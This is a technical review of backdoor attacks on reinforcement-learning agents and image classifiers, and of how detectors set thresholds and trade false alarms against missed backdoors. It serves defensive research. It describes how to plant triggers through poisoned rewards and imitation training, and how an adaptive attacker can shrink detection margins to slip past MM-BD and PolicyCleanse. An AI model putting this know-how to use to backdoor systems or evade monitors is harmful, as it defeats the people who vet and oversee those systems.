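# Deciding whether an AI agent is backdoored: detection thresholds, false positives, and defences that can be applied to any agent

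## Backdoored agents and the cost of a wrong verdict

A backdoored agent behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, then acts as an attacker chose. The trigger can be a few pixels in a camera image or the way another player moves. Researchers have built such backdoors into image classifiers, text models and reinforcement learning agents, and have proposed two kinds of defence. The more common approach is to check each agent for a backdoor, then repair or discard those that fail. The other is to apply a defence to every agent without checking it first. Which approach is better depends on how often the check is wrong, how rare backdoors are, and how much the defence harms a clean agent.

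### How an agent learns, and how an attacker adds a backdoor

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each time step, it receives an observation from its environment, such as the current screen of the Atari game Breakout, and picks an action, such as moving the paddle left. The environment then returns a reward, such as the points scored, and moves to its next state. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Because the agent learns its behaviour this way, it has no written rules that a person could inspect.

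An attacker who controls the rewards during training therefore controls what the agent learns. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) first demonstrated this on deep reinforcement-learning agents. The attacker stamps a 3 × 3 pixel patch into the upper left corner of a small share of the training images. If the agent takes the attacker's target action while the patch is there, the attacker reports a reward of +1, and for any other action −1. Both values lie within the normal range, so the reward record looks ordinary. A strong attacker, such as a company hired to do the training, can also overwrite the agent's actions so that the target action comes up often enough. A weaker one, who supplies a rigged training environment, can change only the images and the rewards. In a third, untargeted version, the attacker rewards random actions whenever the patch is in view, and the agent learns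 to act randomly when it sees the patch.

The targeted attacks needed to alter only about 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%), and the resulting agents chose the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, the backdoored agents lost a life after 20 to 26 consecutive patched images on average, compared with 723 for a normally trained agent. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 states on average and the normal agent 613, so someone watching ordinary games would have no reason to prefer the normal agent.

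A patch attack requires the attacker to alter what the agent observes. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement in two-player games between simulated robots, where the trigger is the opponent standing still for a short while. Wang and colleagues first trained a policy to lose as fast as possible by reversing the sign of the reward and adding a penalty for every step the game lasts. They then recorded games in which a scripted agent played to win until the trigger appeared and followed the losing policy from then on. Finally, they trained a single network to imitate the recordings. The network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, so the agent keeps losing after the opponent starts moving again. The network contains no scripted switch that a careful reader of the code would notice, because the switching behaviour is stored in its parameters.

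In You Shall Not Pass, a game in which one robot blocks another's way to a finish line, the backdoored agent won 49.9% of its games without the trigger and 17.0% with it, while a clean agent won 49.5%. Across four games, the trigger cut the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The backdoor was less well hidden in the Sumo game, where the backdoored agent won 28.1% of untriggered games and a clean one won 35.5%. A longer trigger did more damage but was easier to notice. In a race between four-legged robots, the victim won 40.9% of the time when the trigger was five steps of standing still, and 5.0% when it was a hundred steps.

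Kiourti and colleagues express the attacker's aims formally. Let R(π, E) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in a clean environment E, where no trigger appears, and R(π, E′) the total reward it can expect in a poisoned environment E′, where the trigger does appear. The attacker wants a backdoored policy whose reward in E is within a small margin of a clean policy's, and whose reward in E′ is as low as possible. A clean policy should earn about the same in E and E′. If it does not, the trigger confuses any agent, and the damage is little evidence of a backdoor.

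### The owner's position

The person deciding whether an agent is backdoored obtained it from a third party and did not see its training. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the user either pays a developer to train the agent or downloads a finished one, and can spot suspicious program code but cannot find a backdoor in the parameters. In a review of the field, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out that people outsource training because they lack the skill or computing power to do it themselves, so the defender is weakest where the attacker has full control. Testing the agent's performance on ordinary inputs does not help, because the attacker made sure it would pass.

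Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by continuing to train the agents on 1,000 normal games for 200 passes. The agents' win rates against the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three of the games and fell by 4.9 points in the fourth. A further 500 passes changed almost nothing. Normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so this training gives the agents very little opportunity to unlearn their response to it.

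Proposed defences differ in what else they assume the owner has. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a method for detecting and removing backdoors, assumes a clean environment for testing and enough computing power to fine-tune an agent, though not to train one from scratch. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), who propose *SHINE*, a method for retraining agents so that a trigger no longer controls them, think a clean environment is often too much to assume. For a self-driving car, the owner would need a simulator of real roads and traffic, probably built by a specialist firm, and attackers could also get access to it once the firm released it. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which monitors an agent while it runs, assumes the owner has only the finished policy and cannot retrain it, but it still needs a record of clean runs for comparison.

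### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector computes a detection score and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict of "clean" or "backdoored". The true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Depending on the detector, a case may be a whole agent, a single input or a single time step, and this greatly affects what the rates mean. For example, a false positive rate of 5% per time step would mean about 100 false alarms in a game of 2,000 steps.

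Scores of clean and backdoored agents usually overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If high scores are the suspicious ones, raising the threshold flags fewer clean agents but misses more backdoored ones, and lowering it does the reverse. An ROC curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate over all possible thresholds, but an owner still has to choose a point on it.

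One way to choose a threshold is to fix the false positive rate and accept whatever true positive rate follows. Yu and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about 5% of similar clean runs will exceed it. This does not guarantee that a backdoored run will exceed it too.

The effect of a 5% false positive rate depends on prevalence, the share of examined agents that are backdoored. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 agents are backdoored and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the backdoored agents and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 16% of the 59 flagged agents are backdoored.

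The owner can improve that percentage by being stricter, but this involves a trade-off. The table below extends the illustration by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored agents follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The second row shows the case just described.

| False positive rate (agents) | True positive rate (agents) | Backdoored agents flagged, of 10 | Clean agents flagged, of 990 | Share of flagged agents that are backdoored |
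|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | 9.8 | 99 | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 83.2% | 8.3 | 9.9 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 57.9% | 5.8 | 1.0 | 85% |

By the last row a flag is fairly trustworthy, and four of the ten backdoored agents have gone through.

The owner rarely knows these rates precisely, because measuring them takes many agents of known status. Chen and colleagues tested their detector on five clean and five backdoored policies for each attack scenario. That number is normal for the field, since someone has to train each policy, but it is very small for estimating error rates. A detector that flagged none of five clean agents could still have a false positive rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 59 clean agents with no false flags.

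### What happens to a flagged agent

If the owner rejects a clean agent, they lose a working product and must buy or train another. An owner who outsourced the first agent's training may not have the means to do either. The replacement could also be backdoored, so it may need the same examination.

Repair keeps the agent but changes it, typically by reconstructing a candidate trigger and retraining the agent to ignore it. On Atari agents, Yu and colleagues measured about 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE, with most of SHINE's time spent searching for the trigger. The possible loss of performance is more worrying. A clean agent has no trigger to find, so the search may return a useful feature, which the agent is then retrained to ignore. Fine-pruning, an early repair for image classifiers, deletes the neurons least active on clean inputs and then trains the network a little more.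 Gao and colleagues object that it can badly reduce accuracy in both clean and backdoored models, and that applying it to every model is cumbersome when most are probably benign.

The owner can postpone the choice by quarantining the agent until someone has examined it more closely. If the agent was clean, the owner has lost time and the work spent on the examination. Quarantine can also apply to single inputs. The review describes a defence that runs two versions of a classifier side by side and isolates any input on which they disagree. This suits a classifier because it can give no answer, but an agent driving a car in traffic has to do something at the next time step. It therefore needs a safe fallback action, and the harm from a false alarm is however much worse that fallback is than the action the agent would have taken.

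### When treating every agent costs less

All of this suggests repairing agents without first deciding whether they are backdoored. Yuan and colleagues recommend this for their own method because identifying the backdoored agents is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Gao and colleagues call any repair done without first checking the model for a backdoor "blind removal". A short calculation can determine whether it is worthwhile.

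Let p be the prevalence, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, both counted over agents. Let L be the expected loss from a backdoored agent that nobody treats, which includes the chance that the attacker never uses the trigger. Let r be the loss that remains after treatment, and d the cost of treating an agent that was clean. If the owner treats everything, the expected cost per agent is

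pr + (1 − p)d.

If the owner treats only flagged agents, the backdoored ones that slip through cost L each, and only the falsely flagged clean ones cost d:

p[tr + (1 − t)L] + (1 − p)fd.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that treating everything is cheaper when

p(1 − t)(L − r) > (1 − p)(1 − f)d.

The left side is the loss avoided by treating the backdoored agents that the detector missed, and the right side is the harm done to clean agents that the detector would have left alone.

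With the illustration's rates of p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and L − r set to 100 for a convenient scale, treating everything is the better policy only if d is below about 0.053. The harm to a clean agent must therefore be less than 1/1,800 of the loss that treatment prevents in a backdoored one. This threshold is so low because, for every 1,000 agents, treating everything rescues an average of only half an extra backdoored agent while treating another 940 clean ones.

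The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for selective treatment. Treating flagged agents is better than doing nothing as long as pt(L − r) exceeds (1 − p)fd, which here means a d below about 19. The detector is therefore worth using when d is between 0.053 and 19, even though about 84% of the agents it flags are clean. For rejection, d is the full price of a replacement, which can easily be above that range when the d for a mild repair would be within it.

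The break-even point depends on both the prevalence and the threshold. It rises to about 0.58 at a prevalence of 10% and about 5.3 at 50%, so an owner with specific grounds to distrust a supplier can tolerate a much rougher treatment. Across the four rows of the table, the limit on d rises from 0.025 at the most lenient threshold to 0.43 at the strictest. An owner facing a d of 0.03 would do better to treat everything than to use the 5% setting, but better still to use the 10% setting. Treating everything is equivalent to using the most lenient threshold possible, so a detector with a well-chosen threshold can match or beat it, provided the detector costs almost nothing to run. That threshold is hard to find without a large stock of agents known to be clean or backdoored.

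Examining an agent has its own cost, c, which is added to the left-hand side of the formula and favours treating every agent. When c is hours of computing and d is tiny, c alone can justify doing so. However, the formula also assumes that treatment works as well on backdoors the detector missed as on those it caught, and where that is false, it overstates the case for treating every agent. Many methods use the same reconstructed trigger for detection and repair, so if the reconstruction fails, the detector misses the backdoor and the repair trains the agent against the wrong pattern. For those agents, L − r might be 10 instead of 100, which would lower the limit on d to 0.0053.

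Treating every agent can still be justified. If the backdoor can crash a car and the treatment only slightly slows a clean agent's journey, a ratio of 1 to 1,800 is not hard to reach. But this argument depends on d being very small, so someone has to measure d.

### A clean agent is not the same as a clean environment

Papers on backdoor defences nearly always report that the treatment preserves performance "in the clean environment". These results usually come from treating a backdoored agent and running it without the trigger, so they show whether a backdoored agent still does its ordinary job after treatment. Any loss of performance in that test belongs in r rather than d, because d applies to an agent that never had a backdoor.

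The removal experiments of Chen and colleagues are of this kind. They tested detection on five clean and five backdoored policies per scenario, but applied the removal step only to the backdoored five. This is a natural design for a method that repairs only the agents it flags, but it doesn't show what happens to a clean agent that is wrongly flagged. The main comparison by Yu and colleagues likewise reports results by environment, clean or poisoned, and gives no separate figures for clean agents under treatment.

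Yuan and colleagues ran both experiments, and their Breakout results show that one cannot replace the other. In the clean environment, treatment raised the backdoored agent's average score from 22.33 to 25.35, while the clean agent's fell from 27.50 to 26.27. Estimating d from the backdoored agent would have made a small apparent harm look like a benefit. A likely explanation is that the backdoored agent started out worse and gained from extra training, whereas the clean agent had less left to learn.

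The drop for the clean agent is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, which was 1.32 points before treatment and 0.64 after, so it may be noise. Suppose 1% of agents are backdoored, a triggered backdoor would reduce a Breakout score of 27.5 to zero, and treatment would restore all of it. Treating every agent would then be better than treating only those flagged by the detector from the illustration only if treatment lowered a clean agent's score by less than about 0.015 points. An experiment with this much variation cannot detect a difference that small.

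## Outlier and calibration thresholds, from image classifiers to agents

The difficulty of setting a detection threshold is a large part of the case for applying defences to every agent. Researchers worked out the main ways of setting one on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger makes the model put any picture into a target class that the attacker chose. To call a detection score abnormal, a defender needs to know roughly what a normal score is, either from the other classes of the same model or from other models that the defender knows to be clean.

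### Comparing a model's classes with each other

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a trigger as a shortcut to the attacker's target class. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier read every sign as a green light would require changing a large part of each picture. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a small sticker, changing the pixels under the sticker is enough. The smallest change that sends every picture to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, which the attacker has to keep small to avoid notice.

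For each class, the defender searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign every picture to that class. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. Applying it turns a picture x into (1 − m)x + mΔ, so the higher a pixel's weight, the closer its colour moves to the pattern's. The search adjusts m and Δ until the model puts a set of clean pictures in the chosen class, while keeping the trigger's size, measured as the sum of the mask's weights, as small as possible. The search returns a candidate for every class, even in a clean model, because some change of pixels will push pictures into almost any class. The defender therefore treats one candidate much smaller than the rest as evidence of a backdoor.

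To decide what counts as much smaller, the method uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The defender takes the median of the trigger sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

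Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a ten-class model yields triggers of 14, 52, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 73, 79 and 88 pixels (invented numbers). The median is 65. The distances from it are 51, 13, 7, 4, 1, 1, 5, 8, 14 and 23, and their median is 7.5, so the adjusted MAD is 11.1. The 14-pixel trigger has an index of 51/11.1, or 4.6, so the model fails. The 88-pixel trigger also has an index just above 2, but it does not count because it is larger than the median. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the 14-pixel trigger inflates it from 11 to 20 pixels, which puts that trigger only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean.

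If the smallest trigger were 41 pixels instead of 14, the median and the MAD would stay the same and the trigger's index would be 2.2. The model would still fail the test, but a clean model with one class that is slightly easy to imitate could well produce the same numbers.

The *Neural Cleanse* code includes an example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes that takes about ten minutes to examine. The median trigger size is 64.5 and the adjusted MAD is 13.2. One class has a trigger size of 16.1, which gives it an index of 3.65.

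### Many classes, many chances of a false alarm

A cut-off of 2 can flag many clean models, because a model fails if any one of its classes fails. If the classes' scores are independent and normally distributed, each class in a clean model has a 2.3% chance of failing, so a model with K classes passes with a probability of about 0.977 to the power K. The false positive rate per model is then 21% for ten classes and 63% for 43. To hold it at 5%, the defender would have to raise the cut-off to about 2.6 for ten classes and 3.0 for 43. The traffic-sign model's 3.65 would still exceed both.

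Real models depart from these assumptions. A model's classes share a network, trigger sizes need not follow a bell curve, and ten numbers give only a rough estimate of a median and a MAD. While testing their own detectors, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, and Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, measured how often Neural Cleanse flags clean models.

| Dataset | Classes | False positive rate calculated for a cut-off of 2 | Measured in the MM-BD tests | Measured in the CBD tests |
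|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 21% | 43% | 20% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 21% | – | 40% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 63% | 33% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 90% | 47% | – |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 200 | 99% | 70% | – |

The measured rates rise less steeply with the number of classes than the calculation predicts, but all are far above 5%. Some of the excess may come from how the testers ran the method. Wang, Xiang and colleagues used ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets, and according to the Neural Cleanse code's documentation, a wrong configuration can lead to poor detection. Both groups were also promoting rival detectors.

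The comparison between classes fails if the attacker plants backdoors for most classes, because the abnormal triggers are then the majority. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that attackers will not do this, because each extra backdoor makes detection more likely.

### A p-value from the model's own scores

MM-BD is for a defender who has no clean images and no clean models for setting a threshold. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that anyone with a clean classifier for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one.

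The method uses the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. For each class, the defender searches for an input that maximises the margin between that class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The input can be a meaningless pattern. The search starts from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin. In the poisoned training data, the trigger looks the same in every picture that carries it, whereas birds and trucks vary from one picture to the next. The network overfits to the trigger, which drives the target class's score unusually high and the other scores low. The target class therefore tends to have a much larger maximum margin than the other classes, whatever kind of trigger the attacker chose.

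To reach a verdict, the defender sets aside the largest margin, r, and fits a probability distribution to the remaining K − 1. Let H(r) be the share of that distribution that lies at or below r. The p-value is

p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1),

and the model fails if p is below 0.05. The exponent corrects for the number of classes, because the formula gives the chance that the largest of K − 1 normal margins would exceed r. In a ten-class model, a margin that only 2% of normal margins exceed gives p = 1 − 0.98⁹, or 0.17, and the model passes. It fails only if fewer than about 0.6% of normal margins would exceed r.

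In theory, 5% of clean models should fail this test. In practice, 13% failed on CIFAR-10, 10% on GTSRB, and none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, with 30 clean models per dataset and ten for TinyImageNet. The detection rate ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the dataset and the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trace the excess on CIFAR-10 to the fitted distribution. A ten-class model supplies only nine margins to fit it to, and the verdict depends on its far tail, where there are hardly any data. Their results over all their CIFAR-10 models show how far the intended and actual rates can diverge:

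| Intended false positive rate (models) | Actual false positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 82.3% |

An owner who wanted a rate near 5% should have asked for 1%, but finding that out requires a collection of clean models, which this owner doesn't have.

MM-BD also raises false alarms on clean classifiers whose training data contain far more examples of one class than of the others. It cannot produce a meaningful p-value if every class is the target of some trigger, because then no normal margins remain. An attacker who controls the training and knows the method can also shrink the margin that would reveal the backdoor. One model that Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained this way passed with a p-value of 0.34, though its trigger still worked 96% of the time.

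### Calibrating on clean models

A defender who does have clean models can rank the suspect's score among theirs, with no need to assume a bell curve or any other shape. This is called conformal calibration. If there are N clean models and high scores are the suspicious ones, the basic test gives the suspect a p-value of

p = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that p is 5% or lower is at most 5%.

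A suspect that outscores all N clean models gets a p-value of 1/(N + 1), so a 5% test needs at least 19 clean models. With 18, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, and the test can never flag anything. A 1% test needs 99 clean models and a 0.1% test needs 999. These stricter tests are the useful ones when backdoors are rare, because at 5% most of the flagged models are clean.

The Certified Backdoor Detector (CBD) of Xiang and colleagues applies a variant of this test to a score called the local dominant probability. The defender takes one picture from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records how often the model assigns the copies to each class. Averaging over the pictures gives one proportion per class, and the largest of these is the score. In a clean model, most copies stay in their own class, so with K classes the score is close to 1/K. In a backdoored model,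 a small trigger can move any picture into the target class, so part of the target class's region lies close to every picture. Random noise then pushes copies of many pictures into that region, which raises the score.

For calibration, the defender trains small clean models, called shadow models, on whatever clean data they have. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 of these for each of three datasets and 50 for TinyImageNet.

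CBD comes with a guarantee that it will catch backdoors whose triggers are small and resistant to noise. Let a be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the sampled pictures, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let π be the lowest probability, over those pictures, that a triggered picture still goes to the target class after the noise. Let s be the score above which CBD flags a model. Detection is guaranteed if

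a < σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 1, s = 0.5 and π = 0.98, for example, the trigger's size a must be below 2.05. An owner cannot check this condition for the model in hand, because they do not know the trigger. The guarantee tells them which attacks would fail to get past the detector, and an attacker can still choose a different one.

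The limit on false positives assumes that the shadow models tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is generally true, since a model with little training data is less stable under noise, and their measurements agree on all four datasets. The shadow models' higher scores raise the threshold, which protects clean models but lets some backdoored ones through. CBD therefore lets the defender discard the highest fraction β of the calibration scores as outliers, which weakens the guarantee. With many shadow models and an intended rate α, the false positive rate is at most about α + (1 − α)β. At α = 5%, discarding a fifth of the scores raises the limit from 5% to 24%.

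CBD's formula also subtracts 1/(N + 1) from the basic p-value, so the result can be zero and the detector can flag a model using only ten shadow models. Ten clean models are still too few for a 5% guarantee, because another clean model from the same population would outscore all ten with a probability of 1/11, or 9%.

Xiang and colleagues first tested CBD on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models per dataset, with faint random patterns as triggers:

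| Dataset | False positive rate (models) | True positive rate | Share of backdoors covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| SVHN | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 72% | 40% |

These figures are for the settings of σ and β that gave the widest guarantee, so they are somewhat flattering. A second experiment used more common triggers and chose σ from the shadow models alone. As β rose from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.2, the average true positive rate over three datasets rose from 77% to 86% and then 89%. The false positive rate rose from 0% to 20% and then 25% on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 0% on the other two datasets. The 25% rate is about what the weakened guarantee allows.

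CBD does not detect triggers that warp each picture slightly and differently, because noise easily disrupts them. Xiang and colleagues used this fragility against the attack by classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote, which quickly reduced the attack's success with little loss of accuracy on normal pictures. An owner can use this defence on any model without first deciding whether it is backdoored.

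### A test on ten thousand models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these evaluations in *BARBIE*, covering more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack. They trained 200 clean models per dataset and 200 backdoored ones for each attack. For each pair of classes, their detector measures how much of one class's internal representation the defender must mix into the other's before the classifier's output switches. It then computes averages, differences and other statistics from these measurements, uses 60 clean models to set a normal range for each statistic, and flags models that fall outside.

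On the four main datasets, BARBIE's false positive rate was 2.3% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 3.7% for CIFAR-10, 3.6% for ImageNette (ten types of object) and 0.3% for GTSRB. BARBIE detected at least 91% of models whose trigger works on pictures of any class and at least 84% of those whose trigger works on only one class. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, its false positive rate was a little over 5%.

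These results are good by the standards of the field, but they still leave an owner with many false alarms. Suppose 1% of models are backdoored and a detector catches all of them. With a false positive rate of 3.7%, only about 22% of the models it flags would actually be backdoored. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, about 77% would be.

The low rates depend on a step that widens the normal ranges. Without it, 16% to 22% of clean models were flagged. The likely cause, as with Neural Cleanse, is that each model has too many chances to look abnormal. On any single measurement, a new clean model falls outside the range of 60 others about 2 times in 61, or 3%, and a ten-class model has 90 pairwise measurements before any summaries are counted. More widening reduces correct flags as well as false ones, so the amount of widening is itself a threshold that someone has to choose. Zhang and colleagues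 set it separately for each dataset.

Borrowing a detection threshold from a paper is risky. When Zhang and colleagues tested rival detectors on new models, the published thresholds performed so badly that the team replaced them. They used 30% of the clean and backdoored models to find thresholds that caught as many backdoors as possible with a false positive rate below 5%. On the remaining models with ordinary patch triggers, Neural Cleanse then had a false positive rate of 5% to 8% and caught only 0% to 21% of the backdoors. An owner can't recalibrate thresholds this way because they have no collection of backdoored models to use.

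BARBIE needs clean reference models for the same task, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well it works when these are missing or unreliable. When they used models trained on pictures of clothing as the reference for CIFAR-10 and adjusted the rule by experiment, the average true positive rate was 79% and the false positive rate 5.7%. When 5% or 10% of the supposedly clean reference models were backdoored, the false positive rate on ImageNette rose from 3.6% to between 4.5% and 7.4%.

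### An opponent that searches for the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the outlier rule to agents. It used the robot games from *BACKDOORL*, where the opponent's moves are the trigger. The defender does not know what the moves are or how many steps they last, and there is no image to search for a patch. *PolicyCleanse* therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a probing opponent that earns reward when the suspect agent loses reward. The suspect's policy stays fixed throughout.

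Each training game has two phases. The opponent first moves freely, for 40 steps against the four-legged robots called Ants and for 10 steps against humanoids. It then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the agent's reward. The second phase has to be long because a triggered agent takes time to fail, and its reward for the first few steps looks much like a normal agent's.

For Ants, the defender obtains a reference by running the suspect 500 times against an opponent that does nothing. Let R be the agent's total reward over the 50 steps with its sign reversed, so that a high R means a bad result. The threshold is

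T = median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD(R).

Moves count as a trigger if they push R to T or beyond, which means an anomaly index of at least 4. For humanoids, the criterion is whether the agent falls, because a backdoored humanoid has to fall to lose.

This design avoids two problems of the image detectors. It compares the agent with its own behaviour in other games, so the defender needs neither a list of classes nor any clean agents. Using 500 games also gives a much better estimate of the median and the MAD than using ten classes.

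The higher cut-off makes sense because Guo and colleagues repeat the search from up to 500 random starting conditions and declare the agent backdoored if any one search finds a trigger. If each search amounted to one random draw from a bell curve, 500 searches would almost certainly produce a false alarm with a cut-off of 2, but would do so only 1.6% of the time with a cut-off of 4. The true risk could be higher because the opponent, unlike a random draw, is trained to do as much damage as it can, and it may find a weakness in a clean agent that no attacker put there.

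Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each type of robot and game. The search found a trigger in every backdoored agent and in none of the benign ones. A single search often failed, succeeding within 2,000 rounds of training from at least 11.6% of starting conditions for Ants and 36.6% for humanoids. In a separate analysis of 50 agents, searching from one starting condition found about 80% of the backdoors in three of the games, and searching from three found them all. A run of 2,500 rounds took around six hours.

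Zero false alarms among 50 benign agents means the false positive rate is probably below 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. If the rate is the same in all four settings, zero among 200 lowers the limit to 1.5%. This is much stronger evidence than BIRD's five clean policies per scenario.

However, the two groups of agents differed in more than the backdoor. All the backdoored agents had networks with memory, while the benign agents in every game except Sumo had simpler networks without it. An agent without memory cannot carry the opponent's earlier moves into the observation phase, so these benign agents may have passed because they lacked memory rather than because they were clean. In Sumo, both groups had memory, but the backdoored agents were so sensitive that even an untrained probing opponent could trigger their backdoors. A harder test would use benign agents with the same kind of network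 as the backdoored ones, trained by the same imitation method.

The method also finds only backdoors that reduce the agent's reward. If a trigger makes a delivery robot photograph its surroundings and carry on with its route, the reward doesn't fall, so the probing opponent has nothing to learn from. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method can weaken it, though they argue that such a backdoor would be less effective and easier to notice.

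### Few actions, noisy returns and few clean agents

A defender can apply Neural Cleanse or MM-BD to a game-playing agent by treating each action as a class. But Breakout has only four actions, so Neural Cleanse has only four trigger sizes to compare, and MM-BD has to fit a distribution to three margins. Suppose the four triggers measure 45, 60, 64 and 70 pixels. The smallest has an anomaly index of 2.3, so the agent fails the test. If the second trigger measured 55 pixels instead of 60, the smallest trigger's index would drop to 1.3 and the agent would pass, although nothing about the suspicious action had changed.

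Clean agents also use their actions unevenly. One that moves right most of the time may need only a small change to its input to move right in any situation, and that action would then have an abnormally small trigger. MM-BD raises similar false alarms on classifiers trained on unbalanced data. Robots have no classes to compare because their actions are continuous. At each step, the Ant sets 8 values and the humanoid sets 17.

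A single action is a poor measure of harm, since many backdoors do their damage over a long series of steps. The defender can instead measure the return, the total reward over a game, but this varies from game to game even when the agent has not changed, because the starting position and the opponent's moves differ. Suppose a candidate trigger lowers the average return by half a standard deviation. For this drop to equal two standard errors, the defender would need about 32 games with the trigger and 32 without it, and a search may test thousands of candidates. With fewer games, noise spreads out the normal scores, which increases the MAD and lets weaker backdoors pass. Conformal calibration would still limit false positives if the clean reference agents were as noisy as the suspect, but it would miss more backdoored agents.

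Conformal calibration also needs more clean agents than most owners can get. With five clean agents, the lowest possible p-value in the basic test is 1/6, or 17%. A 5% test needs 19, and training the other 14 may cost far more than the agent being tested. Even for image classifiers, Xiang and colleagues left TinyImageNet out of their second experiment because of the cost of training.

CBD calibrates its threshold on poorly trained models, which take little compute to train, but this could cause false alarms with agents. Poorly trained classifiers have higher scores than good ones, so a threshold set on them protects clean models from false alarms. Poorly trained agents may instead have lower scores than good ones if the score is the amount of reward an agent loses when it sees a suspected trigger. A poor Breakout agent that averages 5 points can lose at most 5, whereas a good one that averages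 25 might lose 10 to a harmless distraction. A threshold set on the poor agents would then flag the good one.

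## BIRD: flagging an agent by how far its reward falls

BIRD scores an agent by how much reward it loses when it sees a suspected trigger. The threshold is a fixed number, so an owner needs no clean agents to calibrate it. Chen and colleagues designed BIRD for image patches as well as triggers in an opponent's moves, which are the only kind PolicyCleanse covers. BIRD requires a clean environment, the agent's policy and its value network, which is a second neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation onwards. Many training methods produce a value network alongside the policy because it helps determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

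### Searching for a trigger with the value network

In an attack such as TrojDRL, the value network learns from the same false rewards as the policy, so it gives very high estimates for observations that contain the trigger. The attacker's action earns little in the real game, so these estimates are badly wrong. BIRD searches for the pattern that causes them.

Let s be an observation, Δ a change to it, and π(s + Δ) the action the agent takes on seeing the changed version. BIRD looks for the Δ that maximises the average of

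Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)),

where Q is the value network's estimate. On its own, this search tends to return noise for clean and backdoored agents alike. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the total size of the change and another for differences between neighbouring pixels. Both favour small, solid patches, the kind of trigger that existing patch attacks use.

To reduce noise further, BIRD uses a small network that reads the observation and sets a probability distribution for the change at every pixel, rather than solving for each pixel directly. The search draws sample perturbations, scores each by the value it leads to, and shifts the distributions towards the better ones. Because the small network reads each observation, the candidate trigger can move or change shape during a game. The search uses the value network only to score samples and does not follow its gradients, because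 they could lead to patterns that raise the value estimate without affecting what the agent does.

A clean agent's value network has learned from true rewards, so its high estimates should correspond to good play. For such an agent, the search should find a perturbation that steers it towards better actions or, if it already plays well, has little effect. Adding the perturbation to the game should ruin a backdoored agent's results but barely change a clean agent's.

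This reasoning suits TrojDRL better than BACKDOORL. The last stage of BACKDOORL trains the final agent by imitation, with no false reward that could teach a value network to overrate the trigger. The BACKDOORL scenario has the worst detection result of those for which Chen and colleagues give exact figures.

### A cut-off of −0.9

The owner runs the agent for a number of games as normal, then for the same number with the perturbation present at every time step. The detection score is

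φ = (average reward with the perturbation − average reward without it) / η_max,

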